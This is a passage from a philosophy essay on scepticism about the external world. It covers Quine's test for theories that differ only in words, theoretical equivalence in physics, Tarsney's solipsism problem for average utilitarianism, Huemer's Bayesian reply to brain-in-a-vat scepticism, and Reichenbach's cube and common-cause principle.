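A patient might wake during an operation after receiving one drug that paralyses her and another that will erase her memory. She feels the scalpel, but she cannot move and will never be able to tell anyone. It seems that she is in pain now, whatever she would have done in other circumstances. So it would seem wrong for Carnap to say that her pain consists in how she would have reacted without the drugs. Her pain is also a conceivable experience, because she is having it. Carnap leaves it out because each person knows only her own feelings. This explains why the surgeon cannot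 check whether she is in pain, but it does not make the question meaningless.

### Theories that differ only in their words

Some disputes are only verbal, and Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, proposed a way to identify them. If someone swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book would contradict the old one, since it would describe "molecules" as parts of atoms. But if neither word appears in reports of observations, both books would make the same predictions. Adeel (2015), in *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination*, explains that Quine agreed with the ordinary reader, who would say the books contain the same theory.

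Quine's criterion requires that the two formulations be empirically equivalent and that some reinterpretation of the terms of one make it logically equivalent to the other. The textbooks meet it because swapping "molecule" and "electron" in the new book turns it back into the old one.

A similar swap of "physical" and "mental" turns "everything is at bottom physical" into "everything is at bottom mental", but it works only if "mental" loses part of its usual meaning. People also use the word for things they know directly, such as the coolness the woman feels when she touches the table. An idealist who says that the world is mental means that its basic constituents are in some way like that coolness. If the idealist gave up this meaning to make the swap work, she would no longer be defending idealism.

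The criterion is not always easy to apply. Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, discusses an example Quine took from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, in which one account says that space is infinite and the other that it is finite and objects shrink as they move away from its centre. Quine thought these were two formulations of one theory. Magnus points out that the finite space has a centre, while no point in the infinite space is special in a corresponding way, so it is unclear how to translate "this point is the centre of the universe" from the finite account into the infinite one.

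Magnus also thinks Quine's criterion can be too easy to meet. Claims about a curved space-time seem to translate into claims about a flat one with Reichenbach's universal forces, so the two descriptions count as one theory under the criterion. Yet some philosophers have argued that one is better confirmed than the other, and Magnus thinks a criterion should not rule out that debate.

Leaving the decision to scientists is not reliable either. In 1926, physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics, Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics and Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics. Schrödinger published what many people still regard as a proof that they were equivalent. Magnus, drawing on work by F. A. Muller, argues that they were not equivalent at the time. In Schrödinger's version, an electron was a wave of charge spread through space, so a small detector should have caught only part of its charge.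 Matrix mechanics had no straightforward way to represent positions in space and did not make this prediction. Physicists later removed the difference by supposing that a wave becomes localised when someone observes it.

Magnus concludes that people can study underdetermination without a general test for whether two theories are the same. If they find a good reason to prefer one theory, the two must be different. If nothing important depends on the choice, it hardly matters whether the theories are different.

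### What philosophers of physics require

Most philosophers of physics think that equivalent theories must make the same predictions, but that the same predictions are not enough to make theories equivalent. In *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, Weatherall (2018) reviews the further conditions they have proposed. He himself proposed in 2016 that a single translation between the theories must preserve both their mathematical structure and their empirical content.

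To test whether two theories are categorically equivalent, a philosopher starts with all the situations each theory allows and specifies which mathematical descriptions count as the same situation, for example because they differ only in their coordinates. She then looks for a translation from each theory to the other that preserves these relations and pairs situations that look the same to an observer. The name comes from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such translations. In *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018), Weatherall himself is somewhat sceptical of the approach, because the situations a theory allows and the relations between them may not capture all of the theory's structure.

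A simple example that passes comes from electricity. One theory describes the electric field E directly. The other describes an electric potential φ, measured in volts, and calculates the field from how the potential changes from place to place:

E = −∇φ

Adding 100 volts everywhere leaves every difference in potential unchanged, so the field and the forces on charges stay the same. If potentials that differ by a constant count as the same situation in the second theory, each situation matches exactly one field, and the theories are equivalent. If they count as different situations, many situations match each field, and the theories are not equivalent. The extra voltage would then be a real quantity that no observation could reveal, like Newton's absolute velocity.

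Electric and magnetic fields give an example of a perfect mathematical match without equivalence. In empty space, and in suitable units, replacing the electric field E with the magnetic field B, and B with −E, turns any solution of the field equations into another solution. But an electric field pushes a charged particle at rest, and a magnetic field does not, so a situation in which a test particle starts to move can correspond to one in which it stays still. *Equivalence and Duality in Electromagnetism* (2019) concludes that this mapping does not preserve empirical content.

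*Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) ranks the main criteria for equivalence between theories. Empirical equivalence, which requires only that theories make the same predictions, is the weakest. The stricter mathematical criteria range from categorical equivalence, the next weakest, to logical equivalence, the strongest. Applying categorical equivalence takes judgement, because a philosopher must decide which descriptions represent the same situation before comparing the theories.

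Other philosophers compare what the theories claim about the world. *Respecting Boundaries* (2023) describes interpretational equivalence, which requires two theories to support all the same claims about the things they describe, including claims about what exists. Recent work has moved towards combining the two approaches. *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology* (2024) holds that theories which disagree about what exists are not equivalent, and proposes a stricter form of categorical equivalence that compares all the situations the theories can describe, not just those their laws permit. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) likewise treats an exact mathematical correspondence as necessary but not sufficient for equivalence.

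The mathematical criteria cannot distinguish a materialist from a realist idealist, because both can use exactly the same physics. They disagree about what has the structure that physics describes, so their views fail the interpretational requirement. Carnap would reply that this disagreement has no content. We cannot use the requirement to refute him, because we can apply it only if we already know which claims are meaningful. But it does show that shared equations and predictions are not enough to prove that two people believe the same thing.

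### Many worlds and a spaceship out of reach

The same dispute has arisen over quantum mechanics. Quantum theory can describe an electron, before it is measured, as being in a combination of two states, such as spin up and spin down. According to the Copenhagen interpretation, the measurement has one outcome and the other possibility disappears, which physicists call collapse. According to the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes occur, each in a separate branch of the universe with a version of the physicist who sees it.

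Yudkowsky had argued that many-worlds is simpler than Copenhagen and so deserves a higher prior. *A note on the description complexity of physical theories*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2010, objects that a prior should not distinguish between theories that make the same predictions. Its example is classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations are mathematically equivalent. A programmer could gradually rewrite a Lagrangian program into a Hamiltonian one without changing its output. If simplicity depended on the length of the program expressing the theory, one formulation might get a higher prior than the other, which the post rejects as absurd. It proposes measuring only the shortest program that produces the predictions. Many-worlds and Copenhagen, if they make the same predictions, would then count as one hypothesis with one prior.

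Some commenters doubted that many-worlds and Copenhagen make the same predictions. One proposed an experiment with a quantum computer that simulates a person. The simulated person learns which of two slits an electron went through. The experimenter then reverses the computation, which erases the person's memory, and lets the electron continue to a screen. Many-worlds predicts that repeated trials will produce an interference pattern. Copenhagen predicts no pattern if the simulated person's observation caused a collapse, but its supporters disagree about what counts as an observation. Other commenters replied that many supporters of Copenhagen do not regard collapse as a physical event and would also predict an interference pattern. Whether the two interpretations make the same predictions therefore depends on the version of Copenhagen.

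Another commenter compared the hypothesis that life evolved by natural selection with the hypothesis that God made everything look exactly as if it had. These make the same predictions, but few people would call them the same hypothesis. The reply was that treating every difference in wording as a real difference also leads to absurdity. Mathematicians can define real numbers as infinite binary expansions or as Dedekind cuts, which are ways of dividing the fractions into two sets. If two physical theories differed only in which definition they used, it would be strange to say that at most one of them could be true. Both examples are convincing, so making the same predictions is not enough to make two hypotheses the same. In a later note, the author described the post as "horribly confused on some levels", though more or less correct technically.

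In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky defends belief in things nobody can observe. Suppose people launch a spaceship at nearly the speed of light towards a distant cluster of galaxies, where the crew plans to found a colony. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the ship will eventually be too far away for any signal it sends to reach Earth. People on Earth will have the same experiences whether the ship vanishes after that point or goes on to found a flourishing colony. Yudkowsky thinks they should still expect the ship to survive, and that whether it survives matters to anyone deciding whether to launch it.

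Yudkowsky argues that the laws of physics, together with facts about the launch, imply that the ship still exists, so its continued existence is not an extra belief. He calls this belief in the implied invisible. A claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so someone with a credence of 0.95 in the laws and those facts together should have a credence of at least 0.95 that the ship still exists. Believing that it vanished would require an additional law, such as one that makes objects disappear when they pass out of reach. *Decoherence is Simple* applies the same reasoning to the other worlds of quantum mechanics.

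This does not refute someone who believes the laws only for the part of the universe that can affect us. All our observations fit the restricted and unrestricted laws equally well. Yudkowsky prefers the unrestricted laws because they are simpler, so his argument depends on whether simplicity is a reason for credence.

But the spaceship does show that two hypotheses can be different even if one person, or everyone on Earth, would have the same experiences under both. The colonists go on having experiences only if the ship survives. Carnap's criterion can therefore accommodate the case, as long as it counts the colonists' experiences as well as ours. Many-worlds resembles the spaceship case, because its other branches contain people who have experiences. Materialism and realist idealism, however, can agree about everyone's experiences, including those of people we will never meet, so the spaceship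 gives no direct reason to think that their disagreement has content.

### How solipsism can change what someone should do

We can also check whether two hypotheses differ by asking whether they could give someone reasons to act differently. Suppose the woman at the table can avoid a mild headache by pressing a button that causes a stranger hours of agony. She will never hear about the stranger again. Pressing the button does terrible harm if the real-world hypothesis is true, but harms nobody if solipsism is true, because then there is no stranger. Her own experience would be the same in both cases, but only the stranger's existence would give her a strong reason not to press the button.

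Carnap could accept that realists and solipsists behave differently. He thought that the images and feelings accompanying a statement often have great practical importance even when they add nothing to its content. A difference in action therefore does not prove a difference in content. For example, a person might leave offerings under a cloud because he believes that an undetectable Jupiter is in it, but his behaviour would not make the belief meaningful. In the case of the button, though, the woman's reason concerns what the stranger would feel, and her own images and feelings do not explain why pressing it would be wrong.

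The difference can matter even to someone who is almost certain that solipsism is false. Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, shows this for average utilitarianism, the view that a world's value is the average lifetime welfare of everyone in it who can fare well or badly. If mammals are the only such beings, and 100 billion of them have been alive at any time in the past 66 million years, each living about a year, there have been about 6.6 × 10¹⁸. Helping one of them barely changes the average. But if solipsism is true, only one such being exists, and any benefit to her raises the average by the same amount.

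Tarsney imagines an average utilitarian called Ava, whose credence in solipsism is one in a billion (10⁻⁹). She thinks that if solipsism is false, there are 10¹⁸ beings with welfare. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others, a million units in all. She calculates the expected value of each option by multiplying the increase in average welfare under each hypothesis by her credence in that hypothesis and adding the results.

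| Ava's choice | Increase in the average if others exist | Increase if solipsism is true | Expected increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the others | 10⁶ / 10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |
| Help herself | 1 / 10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |

The selfish choice has about a thousand times the expected value of the generous one, although Ava is almost certain that it does only a millionth as much good. It has the higher expected value unless her credence in solipsism is below about 10⁻¹². A total utilitarian, who adds up welfare instead of averaging it, does not have this problem, because with the same credences she would expect the generous choice to add about a million units of welfare and the selfish one to add one.

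Ava could escape by giving solipsism an even lower credence, but Tarsney thinks that anything below 10⁻⁹ would be overconfident. He would give at least a 10 per cent chance that the world is fundamentally different from how he takes it to be. Even if nine tenths of that goes to possibilities nobody has thought of, 1 per cent remains for known alternatives. He doubts that any of these is many orders of magnitude more probable than solipsism, or that thousands of them are about as plausible. These are rough judgements, and someone who finds solipsism much less plausible than its rivals could reject them. But if Ava's version of solipsism is empirically equivalent to the real-world hypothesis, she cannot lower her credence in it by collecting more evidence.

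Ignoring tiny probabilities would help Ava, but Tarsney thinks the problem is more general. Suppose an average utilitarian gives a 1 per cent chance to a universe that will only ever contain 10²⁰ beings with welfare, and a 99 per cent chance to one with 10⁵⁰. The same benefit to one being raises the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller universe, so she should base her decision almost entirely on the hypothesis she thinks is probably false. One per cent is too large to ignore. Tarsney thinks average utilitarians must give up their view, find a different theory of decision under risk, or accept that they should act selfishly.

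*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* defends average utilitarianism with the self-indication assumption, a rule that raises a hypothesis's credence in proportion to the number of observers it contains. If all 10¹⁸ beings count as observers, the odds of solipsism fall from about 1 in 10⁹ to about 1 in 10²⁷. The selfish choice then has an expected value of about 10⁻¹⁸, and Ava should help the others. But the rule also favours ever larger populations, and seems to make it nearly certain that there are infinitely many people. In that case Ava almost certainly cannot change the average, and average utilitarianism gives her little guidance about whom to help.

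## Why a hypothesis that fits any experience gains little support

A sceptical hypothesis such as Ava's solipsism must be quite specific to predict exactly what the real-world hypothesis predicts. Huemer argues that the bare claim "I am a brain in a vat" is not specific enough, and that this is a reason to reject it.

### The sceptic's argument

Huemer's opponent thinks that our beliefs about the external world are not even justified, because we have no strong reason to deny that we are brains in vats. Huemer is not trying to answer someone who thinks that any chance of error, however tiny, rules out knowledge. He agrees that the probability of being a brain in a vat is above zero. He reconstructs his opponent's argument roughly as follows, where "a priori" means independent of experience:

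1. I am justified in believing the real-world hypothesis only if I am justified in rejecting the vat hypothesis.
2. I am justified in rejecting the vat hypothesis only if I have an a priori reason to reject it or my experiences are evidence against it.
3. I have no a priori reason to reject it.
4. The vat hypothesis predicts that my experiences would be just as they are.
5. If a hypothesis predicts something, that thing is not evidence against it.
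6. So my experiences are not evidence against the vat hypothesis (from 4 and 5).
7. So I am not justified in rejecting it (from 2, 3 and 6).
8. So I am not justified in believing the real-world hypothesis (from 1 and 7).

Huemer argues that premise 4 is false of the broad vat hypothesis, which specifies only what causes the experiences, namely scientists using a computer to stimulate a brain. He argues that premise 3 is false of a narrow vat hypothesis, which also specifies something about what the experiences are like, for example that they resemble those of a normal human being.

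### Random pixels and competent scientists

If the woman at the table knew only that she was a brain in a vat, she would have little idea what to expect, because a computer that can give a brain any experience could give it a normal life or meaningless noise. To estimate how likely a coherent life would be, Huemer first applies the principle of indifference to all the sequences of experience the computer could produce.

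Huemer illustrates the result with 200 pictures, each 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 pixels tall. A program gave each pixel a random colour from about 16.7 million, and all the pictures looked like the same static. When he played them at ten a second, he could see that the picture was changing but could not recognise any of them when it repeated.

The number of possible pictures has more than seven million digits, and almost none of the pictures show anything recognisable. If a tenth of the colours count as blue, the probability that a given patch of 10 by 10 pixels in a random picture is entirely blue, like a piece of sky, is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. That patch is only a ten-thousandth of the picture. Human experience differs from a computer screen, but Huemer thinks that almost all possible sequences of experience would be just as impossible to interpret.

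A sceptic can object that scientists would not stimulate a brain at random. They would have a plan, and if they planned a coherent life the brain would have one, however rare such lives are among the possibilities. Huemer therefore also considers the different kinds of scientists there might be, and argues that few of them would produce experiences like ours. They would need three things:

- The right purpose. They might want to give the brain pleasure, or the sensation of purple, or to make something artistic or funny, or to show what their own future might be like. Huemer thinks many of these aims make more sense than a perfect imitation of an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century.
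- Nearly perfect equipment. With anything less, the brain would notice hardware failures, delays while the computer caught up, or places that the scientists had not yet filled in.
- Extraordinary skill. The program might run to billions of lines, and the brain must never come across a bug. Huemer remarks that he cannot write a hundred lines of code without producing one.

He gives no numbers. As an illustration, suppose that one in ten possible purposes would lead scientists to simulate a coherent and apparently normal life, and that one in ten levels of equipment and one in ten levels of skill would be enough to do it. If the three are independent, the probability of such a life is 1/1,000. They are probably not independent, since people who can keep a brain alive in a vat and feed it any experience at all are likely to have good equipment and good programmers. The probability would then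 be higher, but still much lower than if nearly all such scientists would choose to simulate a normal life.

### Moving the cost from the likelihood to the prior

Suppose that coherent experience has a probability of 1/1,000 on the broad vat hypothesis, using the invented figure, and 1/2 on the real-world hypothesis. Suppose also that each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2. When the woman finds that her experience is coherent, the likelihood ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/1,000, or 500, so the odds move from even to 500 to 1 in favour of the real world.

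The sceptic can try to avoid this by building coherence into the vat hypothesis. The new, narrow hypothesis predicts coherent experience with probability 1. But it consists of the broad hypothesis and a further claim, so its prior is

P(narrow) = P(broad) × P(coherent experience | broad)

With the invented numbers this is 1/2 × 1/1,000, or 1/2,000. If the believer in the real world also builds in coherence, the prior of that narrow hypothesis is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. Coherent experience now has probability 1 on both hypotheses and cannot change the odds between them, but the odds were already 500 to 1. They also come out at 500 to 1 if only the sceptic adds the stipulation:

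| Real-world hypothesis | Vat hypothesis | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 1 to 1 | 500 | 500 to 1 |
| Narrow | Narrow | 500 to 1 | 1 | 500 to 1 |
| Broad | Narrow | 1,000 to 1 | 1/2 | 500 to 1 |

The results agree because the narrow version of each hypothesis adds only the claim that the woman's experience is coherent. Once she knows that it is, the broad and narrow versions have the same probability. Combining the prior of the broad hypothesis, 1/2, with the likelihood of the narrow one, 1, makes the sceptic's position look stronger than it is, because no single hypothesis has both.

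One of Huemer's narrow hypotheses lists every experience the brain will have, down to a yellow tablecloth and the sound of a river. Another specifies the scientists' intentions and abilities instead. Both predict more than the mere assumption that the brain's experiences will be coherent, but the added detail lowers the prior probability of each.

In the second row of the table, the two hypotheses differ in probability only because their priors differ, so the woman cannot have learned that difference from experience. Some sceptical hypotheses include our evidence, by claiming that it is just as it is but that the ordinary conclusion we draw from it is false. Weatherson (2014) proves in *Probability and Scepticism* that, under standard assumptions, acquiring that evidence raises the probability of any such hypothesis. In the example, coherent experience raises the probability of the narrow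 vat hypothesis from 1/2,000 to 1/501, about four times its prior, and the hypothesis remains improbable only because its prior was so low.

Weatherson concludes that we must either know a priori that such hypotheses are false, although they could have been true, or give up the rule of conditionalisation. Under that rule, a person who gains evidence must give a claim the same credence she previously gave it on the supposition that the evidence was true. Weatherson suspects that we should give up the rule, because he thinks people sometimes have to acquire evidence before they can see what it supports. Huemer keeps the rule and accepts an a priori reason to reject the narrow hypothesis.

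### God and the planets

Huemer finds the same fault in theories unrelated to scepticism. Kepler's laws specify the shape of each planet's orbit, how the planet's speed changes along it, and how the time it takes to complete the orbit depends on the orbit's size. Newton derived these laws from his laws of motion and a gravitational force that weakens with the square of the distance. Huemer imagines a philosopher who tells Newton's contemporaries that God might be moving the planets directly and choosing paths that obey Kepler's laws. Nearly all of them believed in a God who could do this, yet they would have laughed at the theory.

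In Huemer's view they would have been right, because God could have moved the planets in any other way. He could have followed Kepler's laws until any given day and then done something else. Kepler's ellipses are a tiny fraction of the possible motions, so the theory gives them a probability close to zero. Adding that God prefers ellipses raises the theory's likelihood but lowers its prior probability, just as adding coherence did for the vat hypothesis.

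Newton also chose his law to fit the observations, since gravity might have weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square. But he had to choose only once, and the law then covered every planet on every day. If ten such laws had seemed equally plausible beforehand, choosing one would have divided the prior probability by ten. The theory about God needs a separate stipulation for each planet and each day, unless there is a general reason to expect God to act regularly. Huemer allows that theists can give such a reason by describing God's character. For instance, if God is good, he would create a good world. But then the evil in the world is evidence against the theory.

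In *We Can Know*, Huemer puts the complaint differently, calling the vat hypothesis unfalsifiable and concluding that there can be no evidence for it. His argument from probability does not support this conclusion. If coherent experience counts against the broad vat hypothesis, incoherent experience must count for it, although we do not have such experience. With the invented numbers, a life of static would have probability 999/1,000 on that hypothesis and 1/2 on the real-world hypothesis, so it would favour the vat hypothesis by about 2 to 1.

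### Whether the real-world hypothesis has the same fault

Reliable perception does not guarantee coherent experience. If the physical world had no stable objects and its properties changed at random, someone who perceived it accurately would have incoherent experiences. Huemer accepts this, and adds to the real-world hypothesis the claim that the world contains lasting objects that obey laws. He argues that this does not put the real-world hypothesis at a disadvantage, because the vat hypothesis needs the same claim. A brain, a vat and a computer are lasting objects, and they would not work without laws. Once both hypotheses include lawful objects, the real-world hypothesis gives us reason to expect coherent experience, because we would be perceiving those objects. A brain in a vat would not perceive the objects around it, so their regularity gives no reason to expect its experience to be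 coherent.

This reply depends on the rival hypothesis including physical objects. Huemer also applies his argument to a God who plants false images of a physical world, and that hypothesis needs no physical objects. The improbability of lawful objects then counts only against the real-world hypothesis. If only one in a thousand possible physical worlds were lawful (another invented figure), the probability of coherent experience on the real-world hypothesis would fall from 1/2 to about 1/2,000. If a deceiving God would produce coherent experience with probability 1/1,000, such experience would favour the God hypothesis by 2 to 1. Huemer thinks the figure for God is much lower, but he gives no estimate of how likely a physical world is to be lawful. His argument is therefore much stronger against brains in vats than against a deceiving God.

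A sceptic can also point out that the real-world hypothesis makes the woman's exact experiences very improbable. She might have perceived the world just as reliably as an octopus, or as someone in the twenty-sixth century. Huemer replies that every broad hypothesis makes exact experiences improbable, and that he relies only on general features such as coherence and the absence of glitches. In symbols, for a hypothesis H,

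P(exact experiences | H) = P(coherent | H) × P(exact experiences | coherent, H)

If the last factor is 10⁻⁵⁰ on both hypotheses, it cancels when we divide one likelihood by the other, and the ratio is still 500. The ratio would change if the factor differed. A sceptic might claim that it does differ, because scientists with a vat would be especially interested in lives like the woman's. Huemer expects the opposite, because a dull life in a society far less advanced than the scientists' own seems an odd thing to simulate.

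### How to divide the possibilities

The argument relies on the principle of indifference, which is notorious for giving different answers to the same question. Huemer uses the example of a traveller who covers 100 miles in between one and two hours. How probable is it that the trip took less than an hour and a half? If all durations in that range are equally likely, the probability is 1/2. But the traveller's average speed must have been between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and a trip of less than an hour and a half requires a speed above about 66.7. If all speeds in that range are equally likely, the probability is 33.3/50, or 2/3.

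Huemer thinks 2/3 is correct because, over a fixed distance, the speed explains the duration and not the reverse. He holds that we should apply the principle to whatever does the explaining, so we should count kinds of scientists instead of sequences of experience, since the scientists' aims and abilities explain what the brain experiences. He does not claim to have a complete rule for choosing the right division. He thinks both of his divisions favour the real world by a wide margin, and that a sceptic who prefers another should say what it is.

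The economist Bryan Caplan came close to doing so in an online discussion of one of Huemer's books. He asked why we could not compare the real-world theory with the theory that someone is simulating the real world. Huemer replied in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* that the added assumption lowers the prior by at least as much as it raises the likelihood. Caplan answered in a rejoinder with the same title that the prior was certainly lower but need not be low, since brains in vats in fiction are mainly used to simulate reality. He concluded that everything depends on the high prior of the real-world story. Huemer replied in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club* that writers choose perfect simulations because they make good stories, which does not make them likely.

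Huemer is right about fiction, but Caplan's question still matters. Someone who divides the scientists' aims into "simulate a normal life" and "do something else", and gives each a probability of 1/2, will put the probability of coherent experience near 1/2 if the scientists are also competent. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1 and the argument fails. Huemer would call this division unnatural, because the second option covers a huge variety of aims while the first covers one. That is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about what is natural, which we can't check against actual vats. This vagueness affects how large the real-world hypothesis's advantage is more than whether it has one. To remove the advantage, a sceptic would have to claim that a vat is about as likely to produce a perfect imitation of normal life as the real world is to produce ordinary experience.

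The prior of 1/2 for each broad hypothesis also needs a defence. Huemer admits that he has very little idea what the prior of the real-world hypothesis is. He argues only that the prior of the broad vat hypothesis is not vastly higher, since the two hypotheses are about equally simple and general and the real-world hypothesis is, if anything, more intuitive. That is enough to favour the real-world hypothesis if the likelihood ratio is enormous. A smaller ratio leaves less room for error in the priors, and the comparison covers only one rival at a time. If 500 different sceptical hypotheses each had the same prior as the real-world hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio favoured the real-world hypothesis over each by 500 to 1, their combined probability would equal that of the real-world hypothesis.

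### Whether there are a priori probabilities

Some philosophers, including Ramsey, reject the logical probabilities on which Huemer relies. On a common version of this view, people can learn that a coin has a one-half probability of landing heads only by watching coins. Huemer replies that nobody could learn any probability this way without already having some. People cannot observe probabilities directly, so they must infer them from observations such as a long run of tosses. The run can make it more probable that the probability is one half, but does not entail it. Anyone who draws the inference therefore needs a reason to think that the run supports the conclusion. The claim that it does is itself a judgement of probability and needs its own justification. Since this chain of justifications cannot go on for ever or circle back on itself, Huemer concludes that some judgements of probability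 have a priori justification.

The argument assumes that some judgements of probability are justified, which a thorough sceptic will deny. Huemer answers that this denial would not help his opponent, because being unable to tell how probable the real-world hypothesis is would not show that its probability is low or that belief in it is unjustified. At most, it would show that we cannot tell whether the belief is justified. A follower of Ramsey is harder to answer, because he can reproduce Huemer's calculation with his own priors and still deny that someone with very different priors has made a mistake.

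Someone who accepts a priori probabilities may still doubt that they should favour one account of the world over another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, like Huemer, holds that the sceptical scenarios compatible with our total evidence are less probable a priori than the other compatible scenarios. He reports that another philosopher, Das, finds this bias problematic because the sceptical scenarios could have been true. But equal priors for the narrow hypotheses are not neutral either. In the invented example, they would require the broad vat hypothesis to start 500 times as probable as the broad real-world hypothesis, and nobody has suggested a reason for that.

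Bergmann reaches the same conclusion as Huemer for a different reason. In a dispute with the philosopher William Lycan, he considers the hypothesis that a powerful person strongly wants to deceive him into believing that things are as they seem. He argues that this explains his experience as well as the ordinary view does, but dismisses it as ridiculous based on intuition alone. Bergmann was not replying to Huemer, but his deceiver hypothesis is clearly narrow, since it includes the wish to make the ordinary view seem true. Huemer would ask how probable that wish is, given only that some powerful person controls our experiences. Bergmann could answer that any estimate of this probability draws on the same intuitions he uses to reject the deceiver hypothesis outright. They would then disagree about whether those intuitions concern the whole hypothesis or the probability of one part of it.

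A low probability may not be a reason to reject a hypothesis either. Someone who holds one ticket in a large lottery may not be justified in believing that it will lose, although it very probably will. Huemer suggests that this is because she has the same grounds for believing that each of the other tickets will lose, and she knows that one ticket will win. Nobody knows that one of the sceptical hypotheses is true, so the grounds for rejecting them all need not lead to a false conclusion.

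### What Huemer calls a serious theory

Huemer's objection applies to hypotheses that could accommodate almost any experience. He also considers a sceptic who proposes an unfamiliar cause of our experiences that could produce only experiences more or less like ours. He thinks we would probably take this hypothesis seriously, but as a new theory about the nature of reality rather than as a sceptical hypothesis.

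He takes as his model Copernicus, who contradicted what everyone seemed to see by claiming that the earth moves around the sun. The planets sometimes appear to stop and go backwards across the night sky. If the earth and Mars circle the sun at different speeds, Mars should appear to do this, and if it did not, that would have counted against the theory. Copernicus could not have used his theory to explain just any motion, whereas the philosopher in Huemer's story could use God to explain any experience.

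Copernicus's theory overturned only a few beliefs about the heavens, but another serious theory, with equally definite predictions, might imply that most ordinary beliefs, including those about tables and people, are false. One candidate is the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation that runs the laws of physics for a whole universe instead of feeding images to one brain. Its inhabitants would have coherent experiences without any added assumptions. If a theory of this kind gives coherent experience a probability of 1/2, as the real-world hypothesis does, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Huemer's argument does not change the odds. In *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, Bradley (2021) sets the argument aside for a similar reason, because the hypotheses he compares both entail the evidence, and turns to simplicity instead.

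## Explaining patterns in experience by things outside it

Huemer's argument depends on how likely coherent experience is in general. Other philosophers start from particular patterns in experience and ask what would explain them. In the same way, a doctor who sees a fever and a rash may infer that the patient has measles, because measles would explain both symptoms better than anything else she can think of. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction, and some use it to argue for an external world.

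### Russell's hungry cat

Bertrand Russell admitted in 1912 that it is logically possible for the whole of life to be a dream. He rejected the idea because he thought that objects existing independently of us explained our experience more simply. In *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*, Carter quotes Russell's example of a cat that someone sees in one part of a room and later in another. If the cat exists all the time, it walked across the room. If it is only a set of sense-data (the colours, sounds and other things of which we are directly aware), it stopped existing when nobody was looking and then appeared in a new place. The cat also gets hungry between meals whether or not anyone is watching. Russell found it odd that its appetite should grow while it does not exist, and added that a patch of colour cannot be hungry.

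A solipsist could reply with a law of experience: the longer it has been since she seemed to feed a cat, the more likely she is to seem to see it beg. But suppose a neighbour feeds the cat while the solipsist is out. The cat does not beg that evening, and the neighbour mentions the meal the next day. The solipsist's law now has to connect the cat's behaviour with a remark she hears only later. If the neighbour really fed a cat, that one event explains both the cat's behaviour and the remark.

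Schwitzgebel and Moore (2015), in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, find two weaknesses in Russell's argument. First, believing in the external world means believing in billions of people and far more other things, so it is odd to call it simpler than believing in one stream of experience. Second, people also seem to see hungry cats in dreams, where no cat is hungry. Russell answered that science can more or less account for dreams if there is a physical world, but the solipsist doubts that there is one.

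### A cube with shadows on its walls

In *Impressions and the External World* (1938), Reichenbach imagined all of humanity living inside a huge cube with walls of white cloth. Birds fly outside, and the sun casts their shadows on the ceiling. A friendly ghost has set up mirrors that light the birds from the side, so each bird casts a second shadow on one of the walls. The people cannot see or hear the birds, and a repulsive force keeps them away from the cloth, so they have to infer the hidden source of the shadows.

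At first they believe that nothing exists beyond the cube and that dark spots run about on its walls. Then a Copernicus among them looks at the spots through a telescope. He finds that most spots on the ceiling have a counterpart on the side wall with the same short neck or long legs. The two spots in a pair follow different paths, but when one wags its tail, so does the other. When one loses its tail in a fight, the other loses its own at the same moment. He concludes that a single animal outside the cube causes both spots in a pair.

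Chance is a poor alternative explanation. If each spot wagged its tail in one second out of ten, independently of the other, the two would match in 82 per cent of seconds (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). The probability that they would match in each of 100 seconds is 0.82¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. If one bird causes both spots, the probability is close to 1.

The positivists in the cube reply that talk of birds adds nothing to what Copernicus has discovered about pairs of spots. They treat a bird as made up of its shadows, as a wall is made up of bricks, and phenomenalists likewise treat a table as made up of experiences. Reichenbach answered that bricks in the right arrangement guarantee that a wall exists, but the shadows only make the bird probable, because something else could cast them. The bird could also go on flying without shadows after the sun went in.

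The positivists can improve their theory by adding a law of nature that whatever happens to one spot in a pair also happens to the other. They then expect the spots to keep matching forever, as Copernicus does. The two theories now agree on the probability of every observation inside the cube, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Reichenbach thought that the birds were still more probable, and he called it remarkable that two theories with the same predictions could differ in this way. He reasoned that whenever physicists in the cube had found matching shadows elsewhere, a third body had been casting them, so they should expect one here too. He also used the difference in probability to answer the charge that the dispute is meaningless. For him, two statements differ in meaning if possible facts make one more probable than the other, even if nobody can establish which is true. Someone who cut a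 hole in the ceiling and saw birds would still not have established that they were there, because he might be seeing images formed by light from the shadows.

Schwitzgebel objected that Reichenbach's generalisation about shadows is false. A mirror can reflect the light from one screen onto another, and a spot on a thin screen can show through on a screen behind it. In both cases one spot causes the other without a third body. He also pointed out that the reasoning does not carry over to experience. People in the cube have seen ordinary objects together with their shadows, but nobody has compared an experience with whatever lies behind it, because any comparison would consist of more experiences.

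### What the common-cause principle requires

Reichenbach later turned this style of reasoning into a general principle. If two kinds of event occur together more often than chance would lead us to expect, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. In symbols, events A and B are correlated if

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

and C is a common cause of the correlation if it meets four conditions:

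- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

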